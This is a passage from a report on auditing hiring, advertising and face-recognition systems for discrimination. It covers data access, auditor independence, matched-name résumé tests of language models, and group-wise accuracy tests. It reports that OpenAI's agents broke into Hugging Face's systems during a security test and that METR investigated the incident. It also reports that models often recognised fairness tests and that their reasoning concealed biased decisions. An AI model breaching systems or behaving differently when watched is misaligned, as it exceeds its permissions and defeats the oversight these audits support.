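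A safe harbour would protect researchers who use the access they already have, but it would not give them new evidence. Its value would also depend on who decides whether research is in good faith, because a company that decided this itself could withdraw protection from its critics.

### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Companies can withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts how X ended free access to its data for academic researchers in 2023 and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024.

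The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give researchers data. In August 2026, the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list of covered services as platforms, and ChatGPT as a search engine. A company that breaches the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

The EU's Digital Services Act has been slow to give researchers access to platform data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September 2026 talk on the process by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. Researchers ask the platforms for public data, but the platforms disagree about what counts as public. For non-public data, researchers apply to a national regulator, usually Ireland's because most of the platforms have their EU base there. At the time of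 the talk, regulators had not approved any requests for non-public data.

Applicants for data access must work at an academic institution, have no commercial interest in the research and meet data security standards. They must also study a "systemic risk", which can include discrimination, and show that they can't get the data elsewhere. Each platform requires a separate application, and researchers have to guess what data it holds because the catalogues the Act requires are still superficial.

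Platforms defended tight restrictions by arguing that researchers might mishandle sensitive data. As Bruns notes, the same platforms regularly sell such data.

This right of access applies only to very large platforms and search engines, so it would not help someone auditing a hospital's software or a score that predicts reoffending. Bommasani and colleagues want US legislators to consider a similar right of access to hiring algorithms. They fear that their findings about pymetrics will make other vendors less willing to share data voluntarily. If they are right, vendors with a lot to hide will be especially unlikely to cooperate unless the law requires it.

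### Who controls the investigation

An auditor can have excellent access and still be unable to report what they found. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators working inside AI companies keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, access and terms of work. Under these conditions, a company could dispute a finding but not veto it. Although the pymetrics researchers worked under a non-disclosure agreement, they designed, analysed and interpreted their study independently.

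An outside inquiry into OpenAI had much more restrictive terms. It examined an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The inquiry concerned security rather than discrimination, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms in unusual detail.

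Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had agreed on seven questions with the company, and the company set the dates they could examine. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and earlier incidents during training were out of scope. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made unavailable even to its own researchers.

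METR could describe the scope and general terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The company limited direct quotations from the agents' written reasoning to thirty and removed some details of how it had trained the main model. METR said at the start of its report that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It also acknowledges worrying that companies would stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This worry affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Any auditor who depends on a company's invitation is likely to face the same pressure.

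Companies have since promised evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive said in September 2026 that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar commitment. A month later, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

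An auditor who can't get full editorial control should at least insist on the right to publish the terms of the audit agreement and mark every redaction. Readers can then see which questions the auditor was not free to answer.

### Checking for unrepresentative evidence

An audited organization can supply evidence that doesn't represent how its system normally works, either deliberately or because it exported the records that were easiest to find. Auditors should therefore ask how the organization selected the evidence, and check the answer where they can.

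The best way to keep a company from choosing the data is to collect it independently. ProPublica's journalists, for example, took the cases for their analysis from public records, so Northpointe could not select them. Auditors can also use consumer products as ordinary customers or ask volunteers to share their data. The company doesn't pick the volunteers, though they may differ from other users.

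When the data have to come from the company, auditors can check them against the records the company keeps to run its business, such as application receipts and rejection emails for a hiring system. The auditors pick people at random from those records and look for them in the data the company supplied. If the data omit one applicant in ten, a check of 30 people has about a 96% chance of finding at least one who is missing.

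Even if an auditor finds all 100 people from a random sample of applicants in the file, up to about 3% of applicants could still be missing from it. Their absence could seriously distort the results for a small group if most of them belong to it.

METR used a similar check. OpenAI first gave it about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out the limitations of these data, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used an unauthorised message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is good evidence that the transcripts were nearly complete, but OpenAI had also supplied the messages, so METR could only check one set of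 company records against another.

Unannounced tests help when the auditor suspects that a system behaves differently under examination. The auditor sends some inputs through ordinary accounts, without telling the company when or from where, and compares the answers with those from the announced test. Both tests should use similar inputs and run at about the same time, because an update to the system between them could also change its answers. A consistent difference would not prove deception, but the company should have to explain it.

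An outsider can easily run such a test on a public chatbot. Testing hiring software is harder because the auditor needs the help of an employer that uses it. Either test may require the false names and automated queries that terms of service forbid, so a contract or law that authorises an audit should explicitly permit unannounced tests.

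## Testing with matched inputs

In a *matched-input test*, auditors send a system inputs that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the name on a job application, and compare the outputs. They need only black-box access, and they choose the inputs themselves instead of depending on records from the audited party. Most matched-input tests of hiring software follow an experiment that two economists ran on human employers more than twenty years ago.

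### The résumé experiment

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés in 2001 and 2002. The jobs were in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They adapted the résumés from real ones on job websites and usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker ones.

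The researchers randomly chose one résumé of each quality to receive a distinctively African-American name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. The other two received distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. The researchers had found the names in Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each one. They dropped names that people did not readily link to the expected race.

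Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for African-American names, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

Each employer received four different résumés, since the same résumé under two names would probably have aroused suspicion. Random assignment made every résumé equally likely to carry either kind of name, so differences in education, experience and layout evened out over thousands of applications. In each group, 72% of the résumés listed a college degree, and average experience was 7.9 years in one group and 7.8 in the other. Only the names differed systematically, so they must have caused the gap. Records of real applicants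 cannot support that conclusion as easily, because employers may have seen differences in qualifications that researchers did not.

The experiment proved discrimination across the job market, but it could not prove much about any one employer, because each received at most four résumés. An auditor can send thousands of résumés to a single piece of software.

### Running the test on a language model

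If a language model retains no information between conversations, an auditor can submit the same résumé twice, changing only the name, without the first application affecting the second.

The auditor first chooses a task and a prompt, the instructions that the model receives. Ideally the prompt is the one the employer uses, but Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, wrote their own. They told each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a real job posting and one candidate's profile, and asked for a single word, "yes" or "no", on whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview.

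The auditor then chooses names, using many for each group so that one unusual name cannot decide the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, from lists that earlier researchers compiled using US voter and mortgage records. The rest of the application must not contradict the name. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues also changed pronouns, titles and colleges, and removed mentions of a husband or wife. They then asked the models to state each invented applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time in most cases. Without this check, an auditor who finds no gap can't tell whether the model treated the groups equally or failed to recognize the applicants' race or gender.

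Matched pairs also need controls. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models used to retrieve résumés can react as much to non-demographic changes as to changes of race or gender. An auditor who tested only names might mistake this general instability for discrimination. A résumé with no name is another useful control, because it helps show whether a model is penalising one group or favouring another. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored named résumés below the nameless version and others scored them above it.

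The auditor should also repeat runs, because language models usually answer with some randomness. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero removes most of this randomness, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that it does not guarantee identical answers. Submitting some applications several times unchanged shows how often the decision changes by chance. The auditor still needs a variety of résumés, because repeated runs of one résumé show only how the model treats that résumé.

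If exact pairs are impractical, auditors can assign names at random to different résumés, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) used this method with about 361,000 invented résumés. Tests with exact pairs generally need fewer cases, because other differences between the résumés cannot affect the comparison.

### A worked example

Gao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo 24,024 pairs of profiles. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. In 22,628 pairs the model made the same decision about both candidates. In 953 pairs it advanced only the white-named candidate, and in 443 only the Black-named one.

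The pairs with the same decision add nothing to the gap, which is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

If names made no difference, the 1,396 disagreements would split evenly, about 698 each way, and chance would move either count more than about 37 from that number only one time in 20. The count for white names is 255 above the even split.

That calculation treats every pair as independent, but each job posting supplied four pairs, and a model may treat all four similarly. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole postings instead of single pairs. The 95% interval ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points, well above zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

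The gap of 2.12 percentage points looks small or large depending on the measure. The model advanced about 91% of all candidates, so the impact ratio is roughly 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold. Yet it rejected Black-named candidates about a quarter more often than white-named ones. Gao and colleagues note that the gap exceeds the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large US employers, but percentage points are a poor basis for that comparison when overall callback rates differ so much. Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap of 3.2 points meant that white names received 50% more callbacks, while the model advanced white-named candidates about 2% more often. An audit should report both groups' rates as well as the difference.

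### What audits of hiring models have found

The best-known result comes from a University of Washington study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024). It tested three models that turn a text into a list of numbers, so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The researchers added names to 554 real résumés, compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the closest 10% of résumés for each job. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. When the researchers compared Black men with white men, the white men's names did better in every test. These percentages measure how often a gap appeared, not how large it was.

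Gaebler and colleagues found gaps in the opposite direction. They obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of recorded interviews, and made eight versions of each, varying the candidate's race and gender. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated the candidates from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

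Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for racial gaps and 13 for gender gaps. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to favour white names or men significantly. Seven of their results appear below, in percentage points. "None" means the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

| Model | Release | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
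| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | None | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | None | None |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the later training developers use to make models behave acceptably first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence for the older generation comes from a single model. They also argue that a preference for Black or female candidates is no more acceptable than the reverse, because a screener should not decide by race or gender.

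Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models in 2026: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, asking the models to rate applications, accept or reject them, or rank four together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black-named candidates 0.2 percentage points less often than white-named ones, with an interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. They rated Black-named candidates 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a very small difference in the same direction as most of the earlier results.

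To check whether their test could detect a gap, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. Their method measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. For hiring, they collected extra rankings, which let them rule out an average penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places in a list of four. The audit is good evidence against a large gap in these tasks. But it used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, so it could have missed a bias that affects particular occupations or unusual careers.

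### Why the results differ

The choice of names can reverse a result. In Wilson and Caliskan's main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When the researchers used equally common names instead, Black names did better in 51.9% of the tests and white names in 22.2%. The main test is closer to what would happen to real applicants, but the second better separates race from familiarity. Its result is what most complicates reading the 85.1% figure as a measure of racial preference alone.

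Results can also depend on the model version and the task. Gaebler and colleagues found that the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 rated minority candidates higher, while Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favored white names. The first audit asked for ratings of long applications from teachers and the second for a yes or no on short profiles, so it's unclear whether the version or the task caused the reversal. An auditor should report the exact version and the full prompt, and repeat the test when either changes.

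Realistic details can bring out gaps that a simple prompt misses. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found little bias. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models now interviewed some groups at rates up to 12% apart, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Their written reasoning gave neutral explanations and did not reveal the bias. (Marks works at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 Sonnet was among the models tested.)

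Telling a model to ignore gender may have no effect. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that, in a Japanese corporate setting, this instruction did not reduce a preference for women in any of five models. Removing the candidate's name almost eliminated the preference.

The format of the question is another possible cause. According to Vohra and Ravikiran, an earlier audit of decisions about charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or triage. They let the models give equal ranks, though, so a test that forces a strict order might still produce it.

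When auditors ask models to rank candidates, they need to rotate the order, because the first candidate on a list gained 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one in the study. The models always tied four applications that differed only in the name, and they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Ties are sensible when applications are otherwise identical, but auditors can't learn from them how a model would treat realistic applications.

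The models may also have recognised the test. When asked to explain in their own words what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the audit by having the models rank applications of different quality together, and they rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and position. The models then mentioned a fairness test only 2% of the time.

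A mistake in assigning names to applications can create a false gap between groups. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, rewording the instructions seemed to lower Black-named candidates' ratings by 0.32 points, but the applications with Black names were weaker. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. Auditors can catch this error by checking that each group's applications are equally good before adding the names.

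### Paired job advertisements on Facebook

Software can affect job seekers before they apply. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) includes the delivery of online advertisements in the first stage of hiring. An advertiser chooses who may see an advertisement, and the platform then chooses which of those people to show it to.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) separated the effect of an advertiser's targeting from that of Facebook's delivery by running job advertisements with the same target audience, budget and timing. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male, advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and advertisements for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. Targeting could not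 explain these differences because it was the same for every advertisement.

Facebook reported the regions of the people who saw an advertisement, but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records, which include race, to build audiences with white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. The regional counts then showed how many people of each race had seen the advertisement. The researchers also swapped the regions between the races to avoid mistaking regional differences for racial ones.

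The researchers also used almost transparent images, which looked blank to people but not to software, and delivery was still skewed. Users could not have been reacting to images they couldn't see, so the platform's automatic reading of the images must have influenced who received the advertisements.

Facebook could still have argued that lumber and cashier jobs call for different qualifications. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed this objection by pairing jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery driver jobs at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more are women. Facebook's ad delivery followed the existing gender pattern in each pair. The study found no such skew on LinkedIn.

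This design shows that a skew comes from the platform's delivery, but not why it occurs. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, cites an earlier study in which Lambrecht and Tucker found that fewer women than men saw an advertisement for science and technology careers, even though its targeting was gender-neutral. They attributed this to price, since other advertisers pay more to reach young women. A platform that keeps costs down can therefore produce the same pattern as one that has learned stereotypes about jobs.

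In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop US advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode. The settlement restricted advertisers but did not change Facebook's delivery system. In a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements, Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery so that the two groups have a more similar mix of sexes and estimated races. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the system narrowed the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's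 delivery of job advertisements discriminated by sex, although its rulings are not binding.

### Whether names signal race or class

A name such as Lakisha may suggest a poor family as well as a Black one, so an employer who rejects Lakisha might be reacting to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this with birth records that gave the mothers' education. If class explained the gap, names given by better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks than other names of the same race and gender. In all four combinations of race and gender, the relationship ran the other way. For example, employers called back 6.6% of the applicants named Jamal and 9.4% of those named Leroy, though in the birth records 74% of Jamals' mothers had finished high school, compared with 53% of Leroys' mothers.

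The test used about nine names in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect of class. Still, applicants called Lakisha lose interviews whether an employer dislikes their race or makes assumptions about their background because their name is common among Black people. The employer's reason matters more for explaining the discrimination than for showing that it harms them.

Auditors of language models can change how they signal race to see whether a result depends on names. Karvonen and Marks removed names and instead listed membership of an alumni network, using two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones of roughly similar standing. The models still showed bias. Because a college also signals prestige, the researchers then tested whether race played a part. In each open model, they neutralised the part of the internal calculations that distinguished Black from white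 people in a separate set of invented cases. The bias shrank considerably, which suggests that race was at least partly responsible.

Other signals of race might produce different results. Vohra and Ravikiran cite research in which models responded more favorably when race was stated explicitly than when dialect conveyed it. An audit that uses only names reveals little about how a model would respond to an applicant whose race shows in the way she writes.

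A system that deletes names before scoring will pass any name-swap test. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from applications and found that a simple program could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately. They regard the test as conservative because it can miss discrimination that arises from the rest of the application.

### From the laboratory to a real decision

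None of the language-model audits described here tested a commercial screening product. A vendor may add its own instructions, filters and scoring rules to a general model, or use a different kind of model. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest US companies use, must face claims that it discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Testing GPT-5.4-mini with a researcher's prompt does not provide evidence for either side of that case.

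This objection limits what the published audits establish, but an auditor can often address it. If an employer cooperates, the auditor can run matched applications through the actual product, with its real settings and job descriptions. Otherwise, the auditor can at least copy the task closely and describe the result as evidence only about the model.

Even a test of the real product covers only one step in hiring. An advertising system may keep a vacancy from many women before the screening software treats every application equally, and recruiters may then follow or overrule the software. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment with 528 participants in which people followed a moderately biased AI's recommendations up to 90% of the time. Human review can therefore leave a gap in the software's output almost unchanged, but a matched-input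 test of the software cannot measure how much of the gap remains.

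## Testing accuracy group by group

Auditors use a *benchmark test* to find out whether face-analysis software works equally well for different groups, because they can't change only the race of a person in a photograph the way they can change only the name on a CV. They collect cases from each group with known correct answers, run the system on all of them, and compare its error rates across the groups. The result depends heavily on who is in the collection.

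### How Gender Shades built its test

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. They first looked for an existing set of face photographs but found none suitable.

The standard test set for face recognition consisted of celebrity photographs and was, by one estimate, 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One research team had reported 97.35% accuracy on it without saying how the result varied by race or sex. Many large sets also relied on face-detection software to find the pictures, so they could leave out people whose faces the software failed to detect. A US government set called IJB-A avoided this problem and aimed for geographical diversity, but only 22 of its 500 people were darker-skinned women. With so few, one mistake changes the error rate for that group by 4.5 percentage points.

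Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had relatively high shares of women, and the countries' populations are towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. About 270 of the politicians were darker-skinned women.

The researchers labelled faces by skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. People who identify as Black in the United States also have many skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. Three of the six types can apply to people perceived as white, so the scale makes only coarse distinctions among darker skins. The researchers merged the types into "lighter" and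 "darker", partly because a label based on a photograph can easily be one type off.

The auditors labelled people's sex from their names, titles and appearance. The products offered only the labels "male" and "female", and the companies did not explain whether these referred to biological sex or gender identity. The test therefore does not measure how the software treats transgender people.

In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They included Face++ because earlier studies had found that face recognition from Asian and Western developers tended to work better on their own populations. (Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, so the audit was not fully independent of Microsoft.)

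| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker skin | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

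The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, but its figures are consistent with each other only if the rate is the share of each group that the software got wrong.

### What the averages hid

Microsoft's error rate of 10.7% for women is an average of 1.7% for lighter-skinned women and 20.8% for darker-skinned women. An auditor who compared only women with men would have reported about half the rate for darker-skinned women. Comparing only skin types would have shown that Face++ got 16.5% of darker-skinned people wrong, but not that almost all of those errors were on women.

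A system's overall error rate depends on the mix of people in the test set. IBM's product had an overall error rate of 12.1%. If its error rate for each group had stayed the same but the test set had matched the group proportions in the IJB-A dataset, its overall rate would have been about 5%, and IBM could have truthfully reported that figure.

Image quality can't explain most of the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked the results for the 437 South African politicians alone, whose portraits were of consistently good quality and who had the widest range of skin types. Among them, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ and IBM also did far worse on darker-skinned women than on any other group. Skin colour may not be the whole cause, since it could be correlated with face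 shapes or hairstyles that were rare in the training data.

Official portraits are an easy test because the light is good and people face the camera, so the researchers expected more errors on everyday photographs. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are, so the results were a reason to test police face recognition but not evidence of its error rates. The results also describe the products as they were in 2017, before a follow-up audit of the same companies.

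### Default or recommended settings

Face recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a match. A lower threshold produces more correct matches but also more false ones. Amazon objected that the ACLU had run its test on members of Congress at the default threshold of 80% instead of the recommended 99%.

Amazon's objection has some force, because a test at 80% reveals little about a police department that follows the advice, and an auditor free to choose any threshold can probably find one that makes the product look bad. But Amazon chose the default, so it bears some responsibility for what happens when an officer doesn't change it. The manual is also poor evidence of what officers do. Vecchione and colleagues cite research showing that US police departments have searched with composite sketches and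 photographs of celebrities who resembled the suspect.

The ACLU was right to test the default threshold, but its result would have been more useful alongside a result at 99%. An auditor should find out which threshold users chose and publish error rates across a range of thresholds, so that readers can look up the rates for the one in use, even if it later changes.

### The UK's police database

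The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) did report a range. It describes a test of the software, made by the company Cognitec, that UK police forces use for about 25,000 face searches a month in the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million pictures taken of people in custody. The test is a contracted audit because the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned it and helps to run the database.

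The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers. Most came from agencies for actors and extras, and some were teenage police cadets. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity, so the test compares groups by ethnic identity, whereas *Gender Shades* compared them by skin type. The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 real custody images, which included equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

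Each volunteer took part in two kinds of search. In the first, the database contained another picture of the volunteer, which the software should have found. In the second, the database contained no other picture of the volunteer, so any match was false. The false positive rates below are the share of searches of the second kind that returned at least one match.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | White women | Black women |
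|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

As in *Gender Shades*, the results for broad categories didn't show the highest error rate, which was for Black women. At 0.80, the false match rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so nearly all the false matches for Black volunteers came from searches for women.

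Press reports said that the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio applies at a setting of 0.80 and is shaky, because the margin of error suggests that only one white volunteer had any false match at that setting. Still, the software clearly produced false matches more often for Black women. At 0.70 the ratio falls to about five, but the results are worse because most searches for Black women then produce a false match.

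A false match puts someone whose picture is already in the database on a list of possible suspects, so the risk falls on that person rather than the one in the photograph. The wrongly matched person usually belongs to the same group as the person the police are looking for.

The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates police forces, refused to disclose the threshold in use. An official *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that at the police's setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if the database contains them. The software does not reach that rate at a threshold of 0.85, so the police probably use one around 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, about one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database produced a false match.

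The real figure could well be higher. The volunteers' photographs were sharp, while police often search with pictures from CCTV, doorbells and dashboard cameras. The real database also holds about 100 times as many images as the test database, and each extra image is another chance of a false match.

### How the police responded

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The chiefs' council told forces to raise the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

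The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how much useful information the police lost. Some of the missing matches would have identified the right people and others would have identified innocent people, and the figures don't separate the two. To judge the trade-off, an auditor would need to check how many matches in a sample were correct.

Ministers knew of the bias by October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the government did not publish the test until December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had heard about the bias only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this "disappointing", given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

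Cognitec responded much as Amazon had, telling the trade publication Biometric Update that later versions were more accurate and much less biased (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). That may be true, but the police were using the version that the laboratory tested.

The Home Office relied mainly on human checks. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both review a match, and police are supposed to treat it as a lead, not as evidence. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake.

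A year later the police inspectorate found that the checks did not always work. Some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, and some acted on matches without making enough further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Inspectors also found that users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and that the software still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often.

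### When a test finds no gap

The Home Office has chosen replacement software from Idemia, which forces can adopt from 2027. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the software as "without bias". That claim is based on the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same volunteers and photographs. Over a wide range of thresholds, the software found every volunteer in the database and produced no false matches.

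This is a large improvement, but "without bias" is an overstatement. The test included only 60 Black women. Even if none of them had a false match, up to about 5% of all Black women could be prone to one. Gaps also appeared outside the best range of thresholds. At a much stricter threshold, the software found 95.3% of the Black men but only 90.2% of the Black women. The result holds for sharp photographs and suitable settings, and forces will have to choose settings for blurred photographs.

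The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows a different problem. Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to a match. The same volunteers had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022, about ten times each, and the laboratory used Apollo 4 to compare the videos with 180,000 custody images.

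At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some operations, the software gave seven false alerts, involving one Asian man, one Black woman and one Black man. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the laboratory classed the software as equitable. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts. The rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white volunteers, a statistically significant difference. The laboratory judged the software not equitable at that threshold for a more realistic watchlist of 18,000 images.

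Seven alerts from three people are too few to show a gap or rule one out, as the laboratory acknowledges in its own analysis. The software may well favour white people at both settings and make fewer mistakes at 55. Calling the result "equitable" is therefore misleading, and "inconclusive" would have been better.

A gap between groups arguably matters less when errors are rare, and the laboratory expects about one false alert for every 5,700 people with a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 55. But it estimated that 35,000 people passed the cameras on one day of filming in Oxford Street. A similar day would bring about six false alerts, and the test can't establish whether they would fall evenly on different groups.

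### Accurate software in an unjust use

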